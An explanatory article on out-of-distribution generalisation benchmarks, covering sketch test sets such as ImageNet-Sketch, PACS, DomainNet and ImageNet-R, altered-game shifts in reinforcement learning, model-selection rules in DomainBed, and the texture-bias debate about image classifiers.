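# Benchmarks for out-of-distribution generalisation: sketch images, altered games and what they measure

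## What is an out-of-distribution test, and what makes a shift "heuristic"?

An out-of-distribution test measures how a trained system performs on inputs from a different source than its training examples. Researchers build such tests because the usual kind, which uses new examples from the same source as the training data, gives little information about how the system will perform when conditions change. In many of these tests, a person chooses one change to make, such as replacing photographs with drawings or changing a rule in a video game.

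Engineers can train an image classifier (a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list) on photographs of dogs and other things, then test it on a pencil sketch of a dog. The correct label is still "dog". They can also train an agent, a program that chooses actions, on the video game Pong, in which two players use paddles to hit a ball back and forth and each scores when the other misses. After training, they replace the usual opponent with one that stands still. This makes the game easier, at least for a person.

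### Inside and outside a distribution

A system's training distribution is the probability distribution from which its training examples come. It makes some inputs likely, some rare and some practically impossible. An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from that distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different one. A new input can still be in-distribution, such as a photograph of a dog that the classifier has never processed or a Pong rally that runs differently from every earlier one. The pencil sketch and the motionless opponent are OOD if the training data contained nothing like them.

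*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) defines the out-of-distribution (OOD) problem as one in which training and test data follow different joint distributions, written P_tr(X, Y) ≠ P_te(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the correct label. Most machine learning theory assumes that the two distributions are equal. For example, the "probably approximately correct" framework analyses when a model fitted to a random sample can be expected to make few errors on new data from the same distribution. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that no guarantee holds for OOD data in the general case. No model can succeed if the test data bear no resemblance to the training data, and even when a model could handle each of several shifts, the 2024 survey considers it hard to handle them all at once. Anyone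 who claims OOD generalisation therefore has to state the type and degree of shift.

The term "out-of-distribution" also leaves open which distribution is meant. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls the term a misnomer for many applications. In its runway example, one could compare a new picture with the training set or with all feasible pictures from an approaching aircraft, which any finite training set covers only in part. The paper instead defines "in-distribution" by how well trained models perform on a sample. That may suit an engineer who certifies a landing system, but it would be circular for a benchmark. A sketch that the classifier names correctly would count as in-distribution for that reason, so no test could show OOD generalisation. Defining "in-distribution" by source avoids this circularity but requires knowing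 what the source contained.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

A joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), how often each input x occurs. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of each label y given x, and so in the rule that connects pictures to labels. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022), a large image benchmark, illustrates concept shift with a circle labelled A in the training data and B in the test data. No model could label the test circle correctly without some knowledge of the test data, because nothing in the picture reveals that the correct label has changed.

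The dog sketch is meant to be pure covariate shift, because pencil lines replace fur and grass but the label stays the same. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) describes corrupted images in the same way, saying that p(x) differs from training but p(y|x) does not. Zhang and colleagues use two bounds on test error to argue that a benchmark evaluates generalisation best when covariate shift is large and concept shift is small.

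For sketches, though, the claim that P(y|x) stays fixed comes from human judgement rather than from the training data. If those data contain no sketches, they do not determine what label a sketch should have. People decide by looking at the drawing and agreeing that it shows a dog, usually so easily that nobody notices the assumption.

### The parts of a game

A classifier is given its examples, whereas an agent's actions partly determine what it encounters next. The standard way to describe this is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (each capturing everything that matters about the situation at one moment), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action,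 not on earlier ones. Often the agent receives only an observation, such as the image on the screen, and the description then includes a rule that turns states into observations. Training searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much total reward as possible.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write one step of play as a product, much like the product for images:

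p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s, o) p(s′|s, a) p(r|s, a, s′)

Here s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. The third factor belongs to the agent and the other four belong to the game. The agent's factor can shift too, for instance when engineers compress the numbers inside a trained network to run it on cheaper hardware.

| Part of the process | Example of a change in Pong |
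|---|---|
| Starting state | The ball begins next to one paddle |
| Observation | The screen has new colours, and the play is the same |
| Transition rule | The opponent stands still, or the ball flies faster |
| Reward | A player scores for each return and not for each miss |

The motionless opponent belongs in the third row because, for the agent, the opponent is part of what determines the next state. The change also affects the images on screen, which now include long runs in which one paddle never moves. Wibowo and colleagues count such effects as consequences and define the shift by the altered component. By the same reasoning, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule cause no shift, however much the picture varies, but switching them to random moves does cause one.

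A changed reward is a game's closest equivalent to the relabelled circle, because the screen can look exactly the same while the right action is different. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that where rewards vary, the agent often needs some indication of the goal, or no single policy can solve every version. Of the 55 environments they list, 42 varied the state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the transition rule. One varied the transition rule alone, and none varied the reward alone. Kirk and colleagues attribute this largely to effort, since it is easier to change how a simulator looks or rearrange its objects than to build one whose physics a researcher can adjust.

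### What the system may learn from the test

A zero-shot test evaluates a trained system on the changed task with no further training. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as "without a fine-tuning or adaptation period". Fine-tuning is additional training on examples from the new task. A score after fine-tuning reflects both what the system carried over and how fast it learns, while a zero-shot score is meant to measure only what it carried over. Work on images makes a similar distinction between domains, which are groups of data with a common source or style. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that domain adaptation uses a few training samples from the target domain, while domain generalisation uses none.

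A test can be zero-shot without being out-of-distribution (OOD). In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games whose levels a program generates from random seeds, the standard procedure trains an agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range. The test is zero-shot because the agent gets no practice on the unfamiliar levels, but the same generator produces both the training and test levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore classify the data as identically distributed and keep "OOD" for test environments from a different distribution. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires that the training and test versions not overlap, but this alone does not make the test OOD.

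Researchers disagree about whether learning within a single game counts as zero-shot. Suppose an agent with memory loses two points to the still opponent, then changes its play and wins the rest without any change to its parameters. Kirk and colleagues accept this as zero-shot if it happens within one episode (one play of the game from start to finish). Wibowo and colleagues would call it adaptation, and they score the immediate effect of a shift separately from the recovery. The choice of definition can change the result for agents that keep a record of earlier moves, so papers should report the number of attempts alongside the score.

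### Right answers versus refusals

OOD generalisation is regularly confused with OOD detection, a neighbouring field with a similar name that aims to notice unfamiliar inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines the detection problem as deciding whether an image drawn from a mixture of two distributions came from the in-distribution. For example, a food classifier that receives a selfie should reject it, since none of its labels is correct.

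Yang and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution detection from generalisation by what has changed in the test data. Detection mostly deals with semantic shift, where the test data contain classes absent from training. Covariate shift, such as a change of style, is more often used to test generalisation, because the classes stay the same and a correct answer exists. A model that refuses to label a sketch of a dog therefore makes an error on a generalisation benchmark, while a detector designed to flag changes of style would get credit for rejecting the sketch. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) says that detecting shifted data from a model's uncertainty or internal features, rather than generalising to them, has become popular.

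Yang and colleagues allow an exception for some game-playing agents. They suggest that an agent that is non-transferable by design should decline to act in any environment other than the one it trained in. On that view, an agent that stopped acting when faced with the motionless opponent would be behaving properly. A transfer benchmark would still give it a poor score, which is fair only if the agent was meant to transfer.

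### Shifts that a person picks

A heuristic shift is a change between training and test data that someone chose by judgement rather than by a measured distance. A discrete shift is either present or absent. Switching from photos to sketches is both heuristic and discrete, and so is replacing a moving opponent with a still one. Adding noise to photographs is also a heuristic choice, but it is not discrete because the amount of noise can vary. Kirk and colleagues make a similar distinction between game settings. The number of enemies has an order and friction varies continuously, but game modes have no order.

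*AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026) shows how much a shift depends on the designer's choice. In the game, a system has to work out a hidden rule about objects on a board. During training the objects stood only on the white squares of a checkerboard pattern, and in the test at least one stood on a square that training had never used. With one way of encoding the board, errors rose substantially for most rules and passed 80% for several that depend on spatial layout, which suggests that the system had tied those rules to particular squares. The experimenters could instead have trained on the left half of the board and tested on the right, and we can't tell from the checkerboard pattern whether that shift would have been bigger or smaller.

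Image benchmarks have the same gap. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) observe that in datasets of real images from different domains "there is no sense as to the strength of the shift". Suppose a classifier loses thirty points of accuracy on sketches and ten on paintings. Sketches may differ more from photographs than paintings do, or the classifier may lack an ability needed to classify sketches, and we cannot tell which from the scores. Several groups have since proposed distance measures to separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues also object that a simple criterion such as image style does not capture the complexity of real conditions.

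Researchers have good reason to keep using heuristic shifts, because they take little work to create and the results are easy to understand. NICO++, which tries to cover many contexts for 80 categories, started from over a million downloaded images. Each image was checked by two annotators, and about 232,000 were kept. Changing the style of the images or one setting in a game takes far less work. Anyone can also understand a result like "fails on sketches", while a distance in a network's feature space means little to most people.

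People can still do the task after these changes, which shows that it has a solution. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes this a condition of a good test, along with a clear shift and a task that most current models struggle with. White noise would be OOD for a classifier of photographs, but it has no correct label. However, most adults have looked at drawings since early childhood, so a sketch is hardly outside their training distribution. Their ability to name a sketch shows that it contains enough information to identify the object, but not that anyone could learn to do so from photographs alone.

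### From one change to "generalises"

The dispute is over whether developers and readers can conclude that a system generalises from its passing a test with one hand-picked change. That conclusion requires that the test inputs were outside the system's training distribution, that the system succeeded by using the ability the test is named after, and that the success carries over to changes nobody tried.

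*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes networks that label an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty, apparently because curves or strings were enough to pick out guitars in training. A shortcut of this kind is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the task is about. A network that relies on one does generalise, but in a way nobody intended. A network that scores low on sketches may therefore still transfer very well, but with the wrong features.

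The step from tested changes to untried ones is the weakest. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal warn that the ambiguity of "out-of-distribution" lets people believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have made it only in limited cases. Kirk and colleagues suspect that a method which improves generalisation in some settings could harm it in others. Wibowo and colleagues have some direct evidence from small grid worlds, where they altered one component at a time while agents were still learning. They compared three learning methods and found that the ranking depended on which component had changed, and that no method was best under every change.

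## How are sketch tests for image classifiers built?

Most sketch tests take their list of classes from a collection of photographs and their drawings from an image search engine. The collection is usually ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes, including goldfish, parachutes and over a hundred breeds of dog. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", according to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), so a classifier trained only on ImageNet should have had very few drawings in its training data.

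Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. The existing sketch collections they knew of had 7, 125 and 345 classes, and none matched ImageNet's list.

### From a search query to a test set

For each class, Wang and colleagues searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the standard class name, limited the results to the "black and white" colour scheme, and fetched 100 images. They then deleted by hand any irrelevant pictures and any that showed a similar but different class, such as a sea turtle among the box turtles. They wanted 50 images per class, the same as in ImageNet's validation set. Where fewer than 50 were left, they added flipped and rotated copies of the remaining drawings.

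The paper reports 50,000 images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. The copy that comes with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has 50,889, although it is also described as having 50 per class. The extra images seem to have been there from the start. Wang and colleagues report how many sketches two of their models classified correctly, and dividing those counts by the models' accuracies gives a total of about 50,860. An extra 2% hardly changes a score, but some classes must have more than 50 images and so count slightly more in the average.

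Other tests distort ImageNet's validation photographs, for example by adding noise, so a researcher can compare a model's answers on the same picture before and after the change. A sketch of a magpie in ImageNet-Sketch has no matching photograph. The drop in accuracy from photographs to sketches therefore includes the effects of both the change of style and anything else that differs between the two sets, such as pose, background or how typical the animal looks.

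### Penalising predictions from small patches

Wang and colleagues made the dataset to test patch-wise adversarial regularisation (PAR), a training method that makes small patches of a picture less useful to the network. They suspected that classifiers rely on these patches, such as a bit of fur or grass, rather than on the object's overall structure.

The early layers of an image network turn a picture into a grid of short lists of numbers, with each list describing one small patch. PAR adds a side classifier that guesses the label of the whole picture from one patch at a time. The side classifier trains to guess well. The early layers train to make it guess badly, while the network as a whole still trains to get the final label right. The network minimises

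(error of the final prediction) − λ × (average error of the patch predictions)

and the side classifier minimises the patch error. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a patch of fur no longer gives away "dog", the later layers have to combine information from several parts of the picture.

For the sketch test, Wang and colleagues further trained AlexNet, a 2012 network already trained on ImageNet, by adding the penalty and making five more passes through the same photographs. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, the share of images for which its first choice is correct, rose from 12.04% to 13.06%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

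The PAR network's accuracy was only one point higher than AlexNet's, but the two networks often got different sketches right. Both were right on 5,025 sketches, AlexNet alone on 1,098 and the PAR network alone on 1,617. If the penalty made no difference, the last two counts would typically differ by about 50 by chance, but they differ by 519. The gain is therefore not due to which sketches were in the test, though it could still be due to chance in a single training run, because the results for this dataset don't include the spread over repeated runs. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) also notes that PAR started from an already trained network and that this fine-tuning helped its score.

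Some individual answers fit the idea behind the method. AlexNet labelled one Afghan hound a mop, probably because of its fur, and the PAR network got it right. However, the PAR network mistook three keyboards, two of them with missing keys, for crossword puzzles, and AlexNet labelled all three correctly.

Changing the training pictures helped more than penalising patches. The random-convolutions paper passed training photographs through random filters, which scramble local texture but mostly preserve shapes. An AlexNet trained from scratch this way scored 18.09% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 10.28% for the paper's own baseline.

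### PACS, DomainNet and ImageNet-R

PACS is older and much smaller. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* because they thought existing benchmarks, which compared photographs from different cameras or collections, had become too easy. Its name stands for its four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. The pictures come from two sketch collections, a photograph collection and Google Images, and cover the seven classes these sources share (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person).

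Li and colleagues argued that sketches and some styles of art are so scarce that a model has to learn from photographs instead. However, PACS itself contains more sketches (3,929) than photographs (1,670), according to *Fuse and Attend* (2022).

DomainNet is much larger. To build it, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018, *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*) searched several image search engines for a class name plus a domain name, such as "aeroplane painting". They hired 20 annotators, who spent about 2,500 hours removing bad results. Two annotators checked each image, and it was kept only if both agreed, which left 423,500 of the 1.2 million downloaded images. The sixth domain came from Quick, Draw!, an online drawing game which stores each drawing as a series of points. Peng and colleagues joined the points with smooth curves and took 500 drawings per class. They built DomainNet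 for domain adaptation, but others have since used it for domain generalisation, which doesn't allow training on the test domain.

ImageNet-R, where R stands for renditions, comes from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). It has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other depictions of 200 ImageNet classes. Crowd workers filtered the images first, and graduate students then checked the remaining ones. The set also includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so scores on the two are not independent evidence. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes ImageNet-Sketch as semantically a subset of ImageNet-R. That is true of the kind of picture, but ImageNet-Sketch covers classes that ImageNet-R lacks.

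| Dataset | Classes | Domains | Images | Source of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | Photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 9,991 | Existing photo and sketch collections, Google Images |
| DomainNet | 345 | Clipart, infographic, painting, Quick Draw, real, sketch | About 0.6 million | Several search engines and a drawing game |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | Sketch only | 50,889 | Google Images |
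| ImageNet-R | 200 | Many styles in one test set | 30,000 | New collection plus drawings from ImageNet-Sketch |

PACS and DomainNet include both training and test data. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are test sets for models already trained on other data, usually ImageNet.

### Leaving one domain out

With PACS, researchers normally use leave-one-domain-out testing. They train a model on three domains, test it on the fourth, and repeat this until they have tested on every domain. To test on sketches, they train on photographs, paintings and cartoons. Li and colleagues set aside a tenth of the images in each training domain to monitor training, and tested on all of the fourth domain.

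Their simplest baseline was AlexNet with ordinary training on the three domains pooled together:

| Domain left out | AlexNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photo | 87.70% |
| Art painting | 63.30% |
| Cartoon | 63.13% |
| Sketch | 54.07% |

Random guessing among seven classes would give about 14%. Wang and colleagues suggest that sketches came last partly because sketch is the only domain without colour. A model trained on the other three can use colour as a cue, but the test images have none. *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020), which repainted training images in other styles, likewise found its largest gain on sketches.

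AlexNet had trained on ImageNet's photographs before anyone fine-tuned it on PACS, so photographs were never a new domain for it. Part of the 34-point gap between photos and sketches must come from this pretraining, but the table doesn't show how much. Papers usually report the average over the four domains as the PACS result, and this average has the same problem because one of its four scores measures something close to in-distribution accuracy. Li and colleagues call photographs the least useful domain to generalise to, because they are already plentiful.

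### Plain training against specialised methods

By 2020, dozens of papers had proposed training methods for domain generalisation, but their results were hard to compare because they used different networks, datasets and ways of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) set out to compare such methods under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, and released their test software as DomainBed.

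The first version of DomainBed covered seven datasets, including PACS and DomainNet, and nine training methods. One method was empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary approach of pooling the images from all training domains and minimising the average error. The other eight add to this. Some train the network to produce similar internal features for every domain, one gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors, and another blends pairs of images from different domains. For each method and each test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a researcher fixes before training. They repeated the study three times with new random choices and trained 45,900 networks in all.

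No method beat ERM's average accuracy over the seven datasets by more than one point. When settings were chosen using data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% and the best method averaged 67.2%. On PACS, ERM reached 85.7%, above the best earlier result the paper lists, 84.5%.

In 2017, ordinary training gave AlexNet 54.07% on PACS sketches, and the specialised method that Li and colleagues proposed raised this to 57.51%. In DomainBed, ordinary training scored 79.1%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the causes include a larger network (ResNet-50), careful tuning and stronger data augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images. Their augmentation turned one image in ten grey, which seems useful preparation for a domain without colour. They also note that augmentation removes features, and that the score on a new domain should rise if those features happen to be ones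 that vary between domains.

These results mean that a paper cannot claim progress on sketches by beating a weak baseline, but they don't prove that the specialised methods are useless. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that some might overtake ERM with the same network and tuning, and their study covers only the methods and datasets of that first release.

### Choosing a model when the test domain is unseen

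A researcher who trains 20 networks with different settings has to pick one to report. In ordinary machine learning, they can hold back some data from the same distribution as the test and pick the network that does best on it. In domain generalisation, researchers are not supposed to have such data. If they pick the network with the best score on sketches, they have used sketches to build the model, even if no sketch was in the training set.

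Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing. Each makes its own assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains. These are the PACS sketch scores for ordinary training:

| Rule for choosing the network | What it assumes | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best on held-back images from the training domains | Test images resemble training images | 79.1% |
| Best average when each training domain is left out in turn | Test and training domains are samples from one wider family | 73.5% |
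| Best on held-back sketches (the "oracle") | Sketches are available for tuning | 80.4% |

Accuracy changes by 5.6 points between the first and second rows, although the training method and images are the same. Many papers claim a smaller gain than that for a new method. The rule can also change how methods rank. MLDG, a method that rehearses domain shifts during training, had the highest sketch score of all nine methods under the oracle rule (81.2%) and the lowest when each training domain was left out in turn (69.9%). The second figure has a standard error of 3.6 points, so its exact rank means little, but a reader's impression of the method would still depend heavily on which result they saw.

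A more extreme case is Colored MNIST, a set of red and blue handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that work equally well in every domain, beat ERM there by almost 12 points under the oracle rule, but it had no advantage with settings chosen on the training domains.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that papers should label oracle results, meaning those obtained by using held-back test images to choose the settings. They did not consider the oracle a valid benchmark, and when using it they tested each choice of settings on those images only once.

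The same problem arises with ImageNet-Sketch, which TensorFlow distributes as a single test set with no separate portion for tuning. Anyone who adjusts a setting such as PAR's λ until the sketch score peaks is applying the oracle rule, usually with no limit on how often they check the score. Researchers have also had the images since 2019, and a method that survives because it did well on them has in effect been selected the same way.

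### Recent scores on ImageNet-Sketch

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give recent figures in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* CLIP is a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on pictures with captions. To classify a picture, it converts the picture and the name of each class into lists of numbers, then picks the class whose numbers best match the picture's. It needs no training on ImageNet for this. The version that Huang and colleagues used, ViT-B/16, scored as follows:

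| Test set | CLIP, unadapted | Best adapted score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 66.72% | 71.12% |
| ImageNet-R | 73.98% | 79.30% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.08% | 52.06% |

The right-hand column comes from test-time adaptation, in which a method uses the unlabelled test images to adjust the model or its answers. Huang and colleagues compared 23 such methods. On sketches, 19 did better than unadapted CLIP and four did worse. One of those four fell to 35.81% on sketches, although it had improved on ordinary ImageNet photographs. These scores measure something different from domain-generalisation scores, because the adapted systems adjust to images from the test domain during the test.

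CLIP scored 46%, far above AlexNet's 12%, but the two models differ in many ways besides their ability to generalise. CLIP was trained on pictures from the web, where sketches are common, so the test may not be out-of-distribution for it. CLIP was also five years old in 2026, so its score doesn't show how well the best current systems can do.

CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ordinary ImageNet, but the two scores are not directly comparable, because ImageNet-R has a fifth as many classes and its makers chose them partly to avoid classes that are easily confused. As a baseline, *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) gives 36.1% on ImageNet-R for a ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet training.

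### Choices hidden in the construction

Google's ranking determines which drawings can enter the test, and the top hundred results for "sketch of goldfish" are probably clearer and more conventional than a random hundred drawings of goldfish. Because of the black-and-white filter, the images lack colour as well as photographic detail, so it is impossible to tell from a low score alone which loss caused the errors.

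The word "sketch" also covers very different pictures. DomainNet has one domain of sketches from search engines and another of doodles from the drawing game. In DomainBed, classifiers given ordinary training scored 49.7% on the sketches and 12.8% on the doodles. A researcher who had only the doodles would conclude that classifiers can hardly recognise drawings. Office-Home, another DomainBed dataset, groups sketches and paintings in a single "art" domain, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes.

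Some classes are hard to draw recognisably. *The Many Faces of Robustness* explains that the 200 classes in ImageNet-R include strawberries partly because drawings of strawberries are easier to find than drawings of radiators. Using all 1,000 ImageNet classes would also have required annotators to tell drawings of Norwich terriers from drawings of Norfolk terriers. ImageNet-Sketch keeps all 1,000, so people may be unable to identify the class in some of its sketches, which weakens the usual argument that a sketch's label is obvious to people. Testing people on the same images with the same 1,000 options would show how much of the error comes from the classifier rather than the drawings. The smaller class lists of PACS and ImageNet-R avoid most of this difficulty, but they leave out the classes on which a model might do worst.

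ImageNet-Sketch also contains plain mistakes. ImageNet-R reuses its drawings but leaves out some completely black images and the whole "pirate ship" class, which the ImageNet-R paper describes as incorrectly collected. ImageNet's full label for that class is "pirate, pirate ship", so the search may well have returned drawings of pirates. If so, a classifier that correctly found no ship in them would have been marked wrong.

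They also removed mirrored duplicates, which the flipping step had produced. A flipped drawing tests almost the same thing as the original, particularly for networks trained on randomly flipped photographs. Duplicates make the test look larger than it is, but only in the classes that had too few usable drawings, where a few odd sketches can decide the score.

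## Why do classifiers trained on photographs fail on sketches?

The usual explanation is that image networks recognise objects mainly by texture, such as fur or skin, and a sketch keeps only the shape. This would explain why AlexNet classified only 12% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly. The best-known evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment that used no sketches.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

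Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared people with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process a picture by sliding small filters across it. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and oven. To remove visual cues, they converted the photographs to greyscale, to black silhouettes and to outlines drawn by edge-detection software. People and networks recognised nearly all the greyscale pictures. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on outlines.

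That result fits the texture explanation, but it could also arise because CNNs tend to do badly on any image whose overall statistics differ greatly from those of photographs, whichever cue is missing. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images that keep more of a photograph's statistics but combine the shape of one class of object with the texture of another.

One cue-conflict image combines a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin through style transfer, a method that uses the internal features of a trained image network. Software adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its features at each location resemble those of the cat photograph, which preserves the cat's outline. It also makes the correlations between features, pooled over the whole picture, resemble those of the elephant skin. Pooling discards position, so the new picture takes on the skin's pattern without its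 layout.

Pairing the object photographs with 48 texture images gave 7,680 possible combinations, of which the experiment used 1,280. All four networks classified every object photograph and every texture image correctly on its own, because Geirhos and colleagues had replaced any image that a network got wrong. ResNet-50 gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71% for the plain cat. For the cat with elephant skin, its top answer was "Indian elephant" at 64%, followed by lemur and black swan.

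Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern that limits further visual processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
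| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Another group of people, told to ignore the shape and pick the texture, still showed a substantial bias towards shape. However, the percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues blamed the training data rather than the networks' design. If texture is enough to label most ImageNet photographs, training does little to make a network learn anything else. They tested this with Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting. The object's outline mostly survives, but its texture no longer predicts its class.

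A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet included the right label in its top five answers for only 16.4% of the repainted pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures reached 79.0% on them and 82.6% on ordinary photographs. BagNet-9, a variant that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, reached 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version, so the repainting removed most of the useful local information. Training on the repainted pictures also raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%.

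It also coped better with most of the noise, contrast and filtering changes that Geirhos and colleagues tried, though not with blur. They took this as a benefit of using shape, but their other results complicate that reading:

| Training data for ResNet-50 | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Object detection score | Error on corrupted images (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
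| Repainted pictures | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |

The network trained only on repainted pictures was no better than the ordinary one at detecting objects or handling a standard set of 15 image corruptions. The improvements came from training on both repainted and ordinary pictures, so more varied training data, rather than a greater reliance on shape, could explain them.

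### People and 52 models on the same pictures

A later experiment did include sketches. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. The sketches came from ImageNet-Sketch, and seven people each classified 800 of them. Everyone chose among 16 broad categories, so the experiment does not show whether people could match a drawing to the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

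AlexNet averaged 43.4% accuracy over all 17 sets, and an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.9%. AlexNet had given more shape answers than ResNet-50 on the cue-conflict images, so a larger share of shape answers does not by itself mean better accuracy on altered pictures. Noisy Student, which had trained on 300 million images, had the highest average, 82.9%. The best models beat people on 12 of the sets, including those with noise, reduced contrast and rotation. People were more robust on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, and cue-conflict and blurred images. They had only 200 milliseconds per picture, so they might have done better with more time.

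Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues therefore measured error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa:

error consistency = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Here c is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of pictures even if their errors were unrelated. A value of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

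Most models misclassified largely the same sketches as each other, but different ones from people. ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different designs trained on the same photographs, had an error consistency of 0.74. The figure was 0.44 for ResNet-50 and a copy trained on Stylized-ImageNet. This suggests that the training images influence which sketches a network gets wrong more than its design does, although two models with different accuracies can never agree completely. Some models trained on far more data, including CLIP, made errors more like those of people, and their training data probably also included more drawings.

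The study also included five ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training, which trains a network on images with tiny pixel changes chosen to make it fail. Networks with more of this training classified cue-conflict images by shape more often, but average accuracy on the altered pictures fell from 54.5% with no adversarial training to 50.1% with the most.

### Colour, background and lines

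A sketch lacks a photograph's colour and usually its background. It replaces shaded surfaces with dense or sparse lines. It also follows drawing conventions, so an artist may enlarge an animal's ears or leave out its far legs. A single accuracy figure combines the effects of all these changes.

Wang and colleagues' patch penalty raised AlexNet's accuracy on PACS sketches by 8.6 points, from 54.0% to 62.6%, but by only 0.9 to 4.0 points on the other three domains. They connect the larger gain to the lack of colour in the sketches. But a small patch contains both colour and texture, and the penalty discourages the use of either, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

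The white-background photographs from 2018 are more informative. They had no scenery, and converting them to greyscale barely reduced the networks' accuracy, so the loss of background or colour cannot explain why the networks failed on outlines of the same objects. The outlines also replaced shaded surfaces with lines, so the failure could be due to the loss of texture or shading, or to the unfamiliar look of line drawings. The evidence is limited because Geirhos and colleagues chose photographs that all four networks recognised without a background, and because software outlines do not follow an artist's conventions.

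### Suppressing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) challenges the texture explanation most directly. It objects that the cue-conflict images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives a network more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. The "texture" also includes colour and bits of outline. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

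*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports a test relevant to the background objection. When texture was masked out everywhere except on the object, ordinary networks' shape scores rose about as much as they had with stylised training on the original images. A large part of the measured bias therefore depends on where the texture is.

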